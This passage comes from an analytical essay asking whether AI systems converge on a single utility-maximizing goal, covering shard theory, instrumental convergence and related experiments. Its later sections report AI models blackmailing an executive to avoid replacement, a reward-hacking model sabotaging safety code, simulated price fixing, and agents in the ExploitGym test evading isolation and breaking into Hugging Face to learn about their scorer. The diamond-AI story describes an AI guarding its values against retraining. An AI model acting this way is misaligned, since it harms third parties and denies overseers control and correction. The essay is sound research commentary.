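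All of this is planning, but only over a single line of verse. It is rather like the directions to the subway in Agre and Chapman's example, because the model chooses the line's last word in advance and works out the words leading up to it as it writes.

### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

None of these experiments shows whether a network has stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated this by studying models' answers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which one each model preferred.

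A model that answers at random will give circular preferences over three options (A over B, B over C and C over A) 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. The larger models also had firmer preferences, and the researchers could describe their answers well by giving each event an average utility plus some random variation. (If two events' averages are one unit apart and each has a standard deviation of one unit, a model described this way prefers the better event about 76% of the time.) The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

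If circular answers had stayed near 25% in large models, there would have been no ranking to explain. So the result rules out the idea that these models answer such questions haphazardly. It is weaker evidence for a single utility function, partly because the models had to reply "A" or "B". Even an agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps would have had to pick one.

The researchers also asked each question in both orders and combined the answers to cancel out any effect of the wording. This is sensible if context is noise, but on context-dependent accounts it isn't noise. If someone questioned the child in the juice example with the cupboard door open half the time and combined her answers, they would conclude that she had no preference between having juice and seeing her friend.

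*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and got much the same result. The fitted rankings predicted answers left out of the fitting with 94% accuracy on average, and never below 89%. But when the study used the rankings in behavioral experiments, it found a gap between them and what the models did. This is the most telling criticism, because the case for calling the rankings values would have been much stronger if the models had acted on them.

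*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models choices with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from what they chose. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. But the study treats the inferred preferences as tradeoffs within a particular task, not as one set of values for every situation.

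Rankings are also easier to keep consistent than amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $10. No single utility function fit the models' figures. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they don't refute Mazeika's claim about the models' own. But expected utility depends on amounts as well as order, as the umbrella example showed.

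### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another way to look for a fixed aim is to study mistakes. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true, by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and three systems each answer it four times.

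| System | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Second | 7, 7, 13, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Third | 9, 9, 13, 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first is consistently wrong. The last column shows what Hägele and his coauthors call error-incoherence, the share of a system's error that is scatter. Because it is a share, a system can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. The third system is more accurate than the first, but most of its remaining error is scatter.

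The researchers gave models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually repeated each one at least 30 times, and for multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

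The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers predict that capable systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If long reasoning had led to the same wrong answer every time, that would have been evidence against this prediction.

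This prediction goes further than the measurements, because error-incoherence measures how repeatable a system's failures are and measures goals only indirectly. A chess player who badly wants to win will still blunder in different ways on different days. A gadget that always lights up at the wrong chance of rain fails consistently but has no goal. Error-incoherence is still useful for predicting accidents.

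Mazeika's result and this one can therefore both be true. The first is about which of two short descriptions a model picks, with many answers combined. The second is about how its errors vary from one attempt at a task to another. Even rare errors add up over a long task. A model with the same preferences on every attempt could still have a 1% chance of going astray at each step. If it never recovers, it will get through 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time.

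### What long tasks reveal

Present agents complete long tasks and can recover from many of their mistakes. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

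A time horizon doesn't show whether a model's failures are consistent or scattered. A model with a 50% success rate might succeed on each task in half of its attempts, or always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest.

Completing long tasks is good evidence that a system is goal-directed because, as MIRI argues, it requires getting around obstacles. This supports premise 1 of the risk argument and counts against the view that such systems are only collections of shallow rules.

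It is much weaker evidence for premise 2. A model that repairs a program might want the program to work, want to please its user, or want a high score, and these motives lead to the same actions as long as the task goes well. A utility function also specifies what an agent would give up for what, and finishing a task doesn't show that. The goal usually comes from the instructions, so the same model will work just as persistently toward something else when given different ones. Saying that its fixed goal is to follow whatever instructions it has comes close to the trick with the twitching robot.

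An agent can also keep a long task on track by checking the state of the work. When fixing a program, it can run the tests and work on the first one that fails. It can keep a to-do list and reread it when it loses track. Vera and Simon's program for the Tower of Hanoi could continue for as long as there were disks to move, just by checking the pegs before each move.

Two groups have tested more directly how firmly language models hold to a goal, both using models that are no longer current. In the first study, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities. They measured each model's skill at the parts of a task, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those skills should have allowed. A model that did as well as its skills allowed would have failed only from lack of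 ability, not lack of effort. Most models fell short of that level, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as they became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in the text. An agent with a fixed utility function might change its methods, but it would have no reason to change its aim. But an agent that never drifted would only have shown that it can keep a goal it was given. To find out whether it has a goal of its own, researchers would have to change its instructions and surroundings and see which of its tradeoffs stayed the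 same.

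## Would many context-dependent values turn into one goal?

Even if today's networks make different tradeoffs in different contexts, later ones may not. A more capable system could notice that its choices conflict, think about which ones it endorses, and change itself to make them consistent. Writers on alignment call this reflection. If reflection left the system with one ranking of outcomes that it applied in every context, premise 2 of the risk argument would become true, even if it was false at first.

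Shard theorists don't dismiss this possibility. When the alignment writer Wei Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, Turner said he thought many such agents would. The disagreement is mostly about how this would happen, how far it would go, and whether the final goal would resemble the early values.

### An AI that likes diamonds

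In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tells a story about developers who train an AI to make a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The story is only about whether an intended goal can last as an AI gets smarter, so the outcome counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. Turner warned that he had made up many of the details and that many would turn out to be wrong.

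The AI starts as a network that already knows a lot about the world and can imitate people's movements. Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, other shiny things and chairs. At first it learns little more than a reflex to move toward any diamond it sees. Developers then give it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. Shards for winning games and gaining power also form, but the diamond shard is involved in earning every reward, so it becomes the strongest and starts to activate in most situations.

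The developers also offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They penalize it for taking the certain two and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. An AI that learns to gamble here is acting more as if it maximizes the expected number of diamonds, at least in choices like this one.

Next, the AI learns to predict itself. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when she is near them. If she doesn't know this about herself and imagines walking past a bag of pretzels on her way out, she will wrongly predict that she'll leave without eating any. To predict its own future well, the AI has to learn which situations activate which shards, and how further training might change them.

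The AI now has a reason to protect its values. If it judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to, it will reject a plan that would make it care less about diamonds. Turner imagines it testing changes on a copy of itself and going back to an earlier version if its values start to shift. Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the means that serve almost any end. To do this, the AI doesn't need a utility function, only the ability to plan, knowledge of what changes its values, and one value that usually determines its choices.

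Shards that plan ahead might also gain influence without any self-modification. Someone's concern for her health may lead her to avoid the candy store, so her liking for candy is triggered and reinforced less often. But this works only for an agent that can choose its surroundings. During training, developers usually choose an AI's tasks, and they can keep giving it tasks that trigger the shards it would otherwise avoid triggering.

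### The values handshake

By this stage the AI can do almost anything it wants, but its shards still conflict. It may stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If it acquired the 100 first, it would have more diamonds and could still come back to look. Turner thinks that an AI able to rewrite itself would make many changes like this, each giving more of what several shards promote, until it had a single utility function. He calls this a values handshake.

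Some invented numbers show where the gains come from. Suppose that when the AI is near a video game, it spends an hour winning one game, though it could have made four diamonds in that time. When it is near diamonds, it spends an hour making one, though it could have won four games.

| | Hour near a game | Hour near diamonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | 1 game | 1 diamond | 1 game, 1 diamond |
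| After the handshake | 4 diamonds | 4 games | 4 games, 4 diamonds |

The AI would make the choices in the second row if it valued a diamond and a game equally everywhere. Any fixed rate between a quarter of a game and four games per diamond would lead to the same choices, much as a range of prices fitted the hospital administrator's budget. The AI could also make these choices without a fixed rate if it had a new habit for each place. So it can get these gains by resolving particular conflicts, without a utility function that covers everything.

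Turner more or less said this in his exchange with Dai. He thought an agent wouldn't want to spend a lot of computation on strange situations it never expected to meet. Dai replied that an explicit utility function looked like the best guarantee against conflicts in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for similar agents to merge. Dai's point is fair for an AI that expects its circumstances to change a great deal, such as one taking over the world. For an AI doing the same kind of work every day, the guarantee may not be worth the extra computation.

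The handshake also assumes that each shard values totals. A mere tendency to play whenever a game is nearby is not further satisfied when the AI wins four games somewhere else. Turner also says that only the shards active at the time take part. In his story, the shard for human approval is weak and is active mainly around people, in the setting where training began. If the AI reflects alone on a server, that shard may have no effect on the result.

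### What happens in the middle?

A reader of Turner's post noticed that the shards seemed to begin as simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and end up negotiating like rational agents. People had long expected AI to start as a collection of heuristics and become a rational agent, without knowing what came in between. The reader thought shard theory now described the parts of the agent in the same way, and asked, "haven't you just reproduced the problem but inside the head?"

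Turner answered that the gap was somewhat smaller than that, but still substantial. He pointed to the baby who likes juice, whose progress from reflexes to plans fills part of it. But a baby who turns around for juice isn't negotiating with anything, and the handshake requires something that can foresee the results of a deal. Turner said he was trying to write an outline of a program for how an agent made of shards would reflect. He didn't think shards were quite rational agents, and was unsure in what ways the two were alike.

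This gap weakens both the theory and the argument for a single goal. The bargaining argument applies to shards that can already look ahead and compare totals, and nobody has shown that the shards in a trained network would develop these abilities.

### Would the diamonds survive?

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Turner in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Soares did not dispute that a smart AI would settle its internal conflicts, but he doubted that it would settle them in favor of diamonds.

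One reason was that tasks hard enough to require thinking would also reward other things, such as understanding the world and using memory efficiently, and the AI might come to value those. Another was that, along with the diamond goal, the AI would acquire many similar goals, such as ones for glittering things or stones cut in a certain style.

Soares also thought that the result of reflection would depend heavily on how the AI resolved its conflicts. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency in herself could remove it by deciding to care as much about distant people as about those in front of her, or by deciding to care as little about those in front of her as she now does about distant people. People also don't always side with their stronger feeling. A person who loves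 mocking a rival group, but feels slightly uneasy about it, may decide after some thought that the unease was right.

Turner replied that he also expected other shards, but alongside the diamond shard, not in place of it. If the diamond shard was strong when the AI chose a utility function, the AI would reject any function that it foresaw would lead to no diamonds. He thought reflection tended to remove a value when it directly opposed other strong ones, as enjoying mockery opposes kindness. A desire to make staples competes with a desire to make diamonds only for materials and energy, so the AI could satisfy both, perhaps by using some comets for staples and others for diamonds. He still considered the worry a real one.

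Turner's reply works for an AI that already bases its decisions mainly on diamonds and correctly predicts what its new utility function would do. As Dai pointed out, it doesn't help if the AI makes a mistake. It also doesn't tell the AI how to apply an old value when its picture of the world changes, a problem Turner listed among his open questions. Suppose the AI learned to value being near diamonds while it controlled a robot, and later finds out that it is running on many servers. It can't just preserve its old value, because it has to decide what "near" now means.

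Other readers tried to work out which values would last. One thought reflection would favor the shards most closely tied to the planning used in reflection, such as those for doing science or gaining power. The AI would plan around the rest, much as a person plans around an urge to eat ice cream whenever she sees it, rather than treat them as moral principles. Another reader thought reflection was a context like any other, so developers could reward the AI for concluding, while reflecting, that it wanted more diamonds. This follows naturally from shard theory, but it works only if developers can tell a sincere conclusion from one the AI gives because it earns reward.

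The readers also argued about whether people's desire for children had survived greater intelligence and power. Some pointed out that most people in rich countries still have children, even though people have several separate drives that lead to children and no single drive to spread their genes. Others replied that birth rates fall as education and income rise, and that a population that never replaces itself eventually dies out. So far, this value seems to have weakened without disappearing. It is a poor guide to what would happen in an AI that could rewrite itself, because nobody has been able to edit these human drives directly.

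### One principle behind many values

Ngo described another route to a single goal, which he called value systematization. An agent comes to see its narrow values as special cases of a broader one. For example, someone who cares about other people's welfare in ordinary ways may become a utilitarian and think the right action is whichever produces the most welfare overall. The new principle seems to include the old values, so this route doesn't require bargaining.

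Another writer who built on shard theory broke the process into steps. Someone camping in a forest hears crunching noises at night and is alarmed before she knows why. She works out that the alarm protects her from being ambushed by an animal. With that aim in mind, she can also watch for odd smells or movement in the grass, which didn't trigger the original reflex. Then she sees that avoiding ambushes is one way of staying alive, and she continues to more general aims until she reaches a single one. Each step helps her cope with unfamiliar places. The writer thought training would favor such steps in an AI for the same reason and would eventually produce a single-minded maximizer.

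The first step is convincing, because being alarmed by noises is useful to her only as protection. The later steps are more doubtful. A liking for juice and a love of one's friends don't have to be means to something else. If she decides that both are really about well-being, she may give up a friend for enough juice, even though neither of her original values gave her a reason to.

More than one principle can also fit the same habits. Someone brought up to keep her promises might conclude that keeping them is good in itself, or that it is usually a good way to make people happy. The two principles lead to different actions only when breaking a promise would make everyone happier.

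People may also adopt a principle without living by it. One skeptic observed that some people who take up utilitarianism still make nearly all their decisions by their old habits, and would be anxious about losing their other values. A language model could likewise write a good essay on its single guiding principle and still rarely act on it.

### Do long tasks require one goal?

Training could push an agent toward one goal even if it never reflected. An agent that keeps switching between goals won't finish a long task, so rewards for finishing will tend to weaken whatever distracts it. In Turner's story, the AI goes from task to task without being reset, and every task ends with a diamond, so the same shard keeps getting stronger.

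The tasks developers actually use don't all involve a common object, such as a diamond. An agent might repair a program, then plan a trip, then look up case law. If it is rewarded for finishing each task, it learns to stick to its current aim and then drop it for the next. Premise 2 requires the agent to make the same tradeoffs from one task to another, and training on long tasks doesn't directly reward that. A strong attachment to the last task's aim would even interfere with the next task.

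But some things are useful in nearly every task, such as gathering information and keeping options open. Turner's AI learns a power-seeking shard this way, and comes to value power for itself as well as for getting diamonds. Varied training could therefore strengthen a few common tendencies without producing one goal. To find out whether power had become the main goal, researchers would need to see what the agent gave up to gain power when the task didn't call for it.

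### Why would a system repair itself?

Both the handshake and systematization assume an agent that examines and changes its own values, but Grace doubts that every capable system would do this. Her house-tidying machine has no reflex that leads it to think about improving itself, so it is under "zero pressure" to become more coherent. It might go on tidying for years with preferences that no utility function fits.

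Grace makes an exception for designs whose reflexes direct their thinking in ways that lead them to change themselves. Language models can reason in words about their own inconsistencies, so they are closer to this exception than to the tidying machine. But a system can notice a conflict without removing it. The person who hides the Oreos in a cupboard understands her inconsistency, but she works around it instead of resolving it.

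Grace grants that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on systems that can modify themselves, though the coherence theorems don't show that this pressure would produce a maximizer. She adds that the pressure could be weak or strong, and that we would have to measure how fast it changed a given system. Customers might push the other way. If maximizers do harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, people will prefer less single-minded systems, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

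Even an agent that tries to become consistent may not succeed. In Grace's example, an agent has these preferences:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears. When it compares them directly, it prefers oranges. But it also prefers pears to apples, and apples to bananas, which it likes exactly as much as oranges, so by that route it prefers pears. It compromises by deciding to like oranges and pears equally:

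apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

These preferences still go in a circle, so no utility function fits them either. Suppose a trader charges the agent a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers and nothing for swaps between fruits it likes equally. Going from apple to pear to orange to banana and back to apple cost the agent three cents before the repair and costs two cents after it.

Reversing a preference would have worked where declaring a tie did not. The agent has three preferences it could reverse, and each leads to a different result:

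| Preference it reverses | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| Apples over bananas | Bananas and oranges, pears, apples |
| Oranges over pears | Pears, apples, bananas and oranges |
| Pears over apples | Apples, bananas and oranges, pears |

All three orders are consistent, and the original preferences give no reason to choose one over another. This is a small example of Soares's point about reflection. Someone who knew all of the agent's preferences about fruit, but not how it repaired them, couldn't predict which fruit it would end up liking best.

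Grace suspected that failed repairs were rarer than successful ones, and wasn't sure her example was a good model. A careful agent could check all its preferences before changing any, which is easy with four fruits. With 500 outcomes, the number Mazeika and colleagues used, there are 124,750 pairs to compare, and more if the answers depend on context. The agent could also fit one ranking to all its choices, as those researchers did from outside, and follow that ranking from then on. This would remove every circular preference at once, but the agent would have to override any preferences that didn't fit the ranking.

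### What would convergence look like?

Researchers could look for convergence during training by saving copies of a network at different stages and testing each in many contexts. If the network's values are converging, its tradeoffs in different contexts should become more alike, and features that don't affect the outcome should lose their influence. In the maze network, the straight-line distance to the cheese should matter less as training continues. Larger language models give less circular answers, which points toward convergence, but this evidence comes from comparing different models rather than following one model through training. In the coin-flip test, post-training made one of Claude's preferences apply in more contexts, which could happen without several preferences merging into one.

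To test whether reflection unifies a model's values, researchers could show the model its own conflicting choices, let it think about them, and then test it in new contexts without changing the network or reminding it of its conclusions. If reflection had unified its values, its choices would fit one ranking. Researchers should also repeat the test many times, because if different runs ended in different rankings, reflection would have produced consistency without a predictable goal. Existing results on longer reasoning are mixed. The research that Andrews cites on the axioms favors convergence within a single answer, while the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured count slightly against it.

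To test for self-modification, researchers could give an agent control over something that shapes its later behavior, such as its standing instructions or the examples that will train its successor, and then assign it ordinary work without mentioning consistency. Grace expects that if the pressure toward coherence is weak, nobody will ever see an incoherent AI make itself more coherent. An agent that did so unprompted, even though its work suffered, would be strong evidence for Turner's handshake. If the agent instead protected one strong value from retraining and left its other conflicts alone, Turner would be right that an AI guards its values, but the agent would not have become a maximizer.

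## Which dangers need a utility maximizer, and which do not?

Suppose AI systems become very capable but never develop unified values, so they keep making different tradeoffs in different contexts. Premise 2 of the risk argument would then be false, but that would not make all the other premises false.

| Premise | If values stay context-dependent |
|---|---|
| 1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed | Stands |
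| 2. They will approximate expected-utility maximizers | Fails |
| 3. Most utility functions favor gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Weakens, because the systems no longer have a single utility function |
| 4. Training will not reliably produce the intended utility function | Stands if it is restated as a claim about behavior |
| 5. Such systems will be able to prevail over people | Stands as a claim about ability |

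### Pursuing a goal without taking every opportunity

Premise 1 stands because a system can pursue a goal persistently today and have a different one tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support a similar premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they grant that AI has no wants of its own, but think we can reason about advanced AI as though it did. MIRI's argument about obstacles supports this reasoning, but only while the system has a task to finish. An agent that gets past every obstacle to repairing a program needn't want anything once the program works.

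Grace places her pseudo-agents on a spectrum. At one end is a thermostat, followed by a cleverer one that might also control the windows. Near the other end is a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even if that means paying for research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. The far end is exact utility maximization, which no physical system reaches because it takes too much computation. Grace's "weak pseudo-agents" make some outcome much more likely but act even less like maximizers than people do.

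A system's place on the spectrum affects how much it will fight over resources. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are probably rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy. Weak pseudo-agents would seldom push their projects that far. Grace imagines a world where some AI systems trade stocks, some direct traffic and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they don't invent technology for manipulating everyone's brains, because they only behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

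Someone trying to make Walmart profitable can still do harm. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in its simulated business, which is an ordinary human crime. Grace also says that people are already enough like maximizers to be alarming, though they may not be very far along the spectrum. She considers it an empirical question how much goal-directedness would cause disaster, and nobody has measured it. If her argument is right, catastrophe is less likely at a given level of ability, but the argument doesn't identify a safe level.

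*The Resource Frame* (2026), a revision of *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), gives a reason to expect systems that don't pursue goals of their own. Its author is Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Evolution selected whole organisms that survived and reproduced, so everything else about them depends on staying alive. Training selects the numbers inside a network for how well the network does a task, not for whether it survives. Drexler thinks the usual result is responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He accepts that instrumental convergence holds for systems that act on final goals, but complains that many writers drop this condition and apply the idea to anything intelligent.

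Drexler still thinks AI can be dangerous. Language models learn from text by and about people who want power and want to go on living, and some contexts can bring out those patterns. He worries most that companies will select systems for pleasing people, and that this will damage people's judgment and abilities, much as social media designed to hold attention has made people addicted and polarized. This can happen even if no system maximizes utility or wants anything.

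He also argues that the burden of proof is on people who consider capable AI inherently dangerous, because they must show that all of it is, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. This works against anyone who says that disaster is inevitable. But the risk argument is about what companies are likely to build, and they may not use a safe design even if one exists.

### Do most goals still lead to power?

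Premise 3 is about utility functions, so it may seem irrelevant to systems that don't have one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argued that a similar tendency appears in many systems that don't choose optimally. (This is the same Turner who developed shard theory.)

Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximizer goes right in the other four.

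An agent that is only more likely to choose the better endings has the same tendency. Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the agent chooses each ending with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score.

| Score for death | Chance that Pac-Man dies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0 | 9% |

The two orders where death scores highest are the only ones in which Pac-Man is more likely to die than to live. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a rule that uses no utilities. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it chooses survival for the other five.

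All of these decision-makers are retargetable, meaning that someone can redirect them from one kind of outcome to a second by changing a setting. If death comes first in an order, swapping its score with the cherry's gives an order in which Pac-Man lives, and so does swapping its score with the apple's. These swaps never produce the same order twice, so at least twice as many settings favor life as favor death. The general theorem is that if *n* such swaps are available, at least *n* times as many settings favor the second kind of outcome as the first. Turner and Tadepalli call staying alive a form of power-seeking because it leaves more options open.

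A program that always goes left is not retargetable, since no setting changes what it does. Grace's machine of house-tidying reflexes is much the same. A language model agent is retargetable, because its users keep giving it new goals. So the theorem may apply better to systems that take their goals from the context than to systems with one fixed goal.

The theorem also depends on whether the settings rank outcomes or actions. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent starts with five possible moves. Suppose climbing down a ladder is the only one that will keep it alive. If the settings rank places the agent might eventually reach, most of them will lead it down the ladder. But if they rank the moves, and each move is equally likely to come first, four out of five settings will lead to its death. An agent with only habits of movement therefore has no general tendency to survive. An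 agent that chooses its movements by their predicted results, like the baby who has learned to plan for juice, might have such a tendency.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. An early method called DQN never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so it couldn't be trained to go anywhere else, whatever the reward. A method that explores more widely can learn to fetch whichever treasure the designers reward. On this view, power-seeking is rare in weak systems because they can't do anything complicated.

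But the theorem counts every rearrangement of the settings once, and developers don't choose goals by shuffling outcomes. It therefore doesn't establish whether most of the goals they do choose favor power. An agent that stays alive in a maze is also doing much less than one that takes power from people. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build agents that do this.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that even perfect maximizers would show most of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines an ideally rational superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. He finds no general lean toward survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources.

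Gallow's explanation is that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, a superintelligence that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it first gathered resources. The three tendencies he does find support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. One of them is also in dispute, because Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

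Gallow largely agrees with Turner and Tadepalli about keeping options open, so this is the best-supported part of premise 3, but it may predict little. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the absence of power-seeking in weaker systems is only limited reassurance about stronger ones.

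An agent may also want power but care about other things enough to limit how it pursues it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which seek power but don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad makes a similar point about agents with several goals. In a context-dependent agent, however, these other values restrain it only if they are active when it has an opportunity to gain power. Thorstad presumably still has his reasons for not robbing a bank when he is inside one, but an AI's reasons might not carry over from one context to another. Context-dependence therefore weakens an agent's drive for power, but it can also weaken the values that restrain that drive.

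### Right on average, wrong in places

A system with no single utility function can't have the wrong one, so premise 4 needs to be restated as the claim that training will not reliably produce the intended behavior in every context that matters.

Grace doubts that there will be a large gap between what developers intend and what they get. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats a single pleasant moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks very wrong, but networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, a mistake that only someone drawing from memory would make. She thinks a network could learn human values from examples as accurately as it learns faces. Small errors may not matter much, because people's values also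 differ.

This is a good reply to the idea that a small gap in a list of values must ruin everything. But a system could be close to human values on average and still be terribly wrong in a few contexts. Those errors would be harder to spot than a missing nose on a face, because nobody can see what a system would do in a situation it hasn't yet met.

Premise 5 is mostly about ability, so the structure of a system's values doesn't affect it directly. But to take control from people, a system would have to keep working against them long enough to succeed, which is less likely if its motives keep changing. Other kinds of harm don't require such sustained effort.

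### Blackmail and sabotage

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 language models from several developers in simulated companies. The models had harmless business goals and could read and send email without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the company's email that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the model's goal also conflicted with the company's new strategy, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models hardly ever did this. Telling them not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

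The models behaved that afternoon as premise 3 would predict, but they could have done so without a lasting wish to survive. The threat of replacement could have triggered a pattern learned from fiction, as the persona accounts suggest.

The scenarios were highly artificial. The researchers closed off most of the other ways to prevent the replacement, and they put the affair and the threat close together in a few emails, which made blackmail an obvious next step in the story. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Anthropic had not seen this behavior in real use. The rates are very weak evidence of how often deployed models would blackmail anyone, but they show how much a model's conduct can change with its circumstances.

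In a second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a pre-trained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

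The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but mostly didn't go on to other kinds of misconduct. GPT-4o had responded similarly when users said they needed insecure code for a class.

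The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and told the model about the cheats, so the study doesn't show how often normal training goes wrong in this way. Its most useful result here is the difference between the model's behavior in conversation and in agentic work. A single hidden bad goal might also have produced this difference, but we don't need to assume one if the safety training changed the model's behavior mainly in contexts like those it used.

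### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. It was told that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified weakness.

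OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got deep into its systems.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents weren't mainly trying to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. Most of them broke into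 Hugging Face to look for information about this scorer. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their records, and they could have had perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

The researchers used an AI system to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave while joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
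|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
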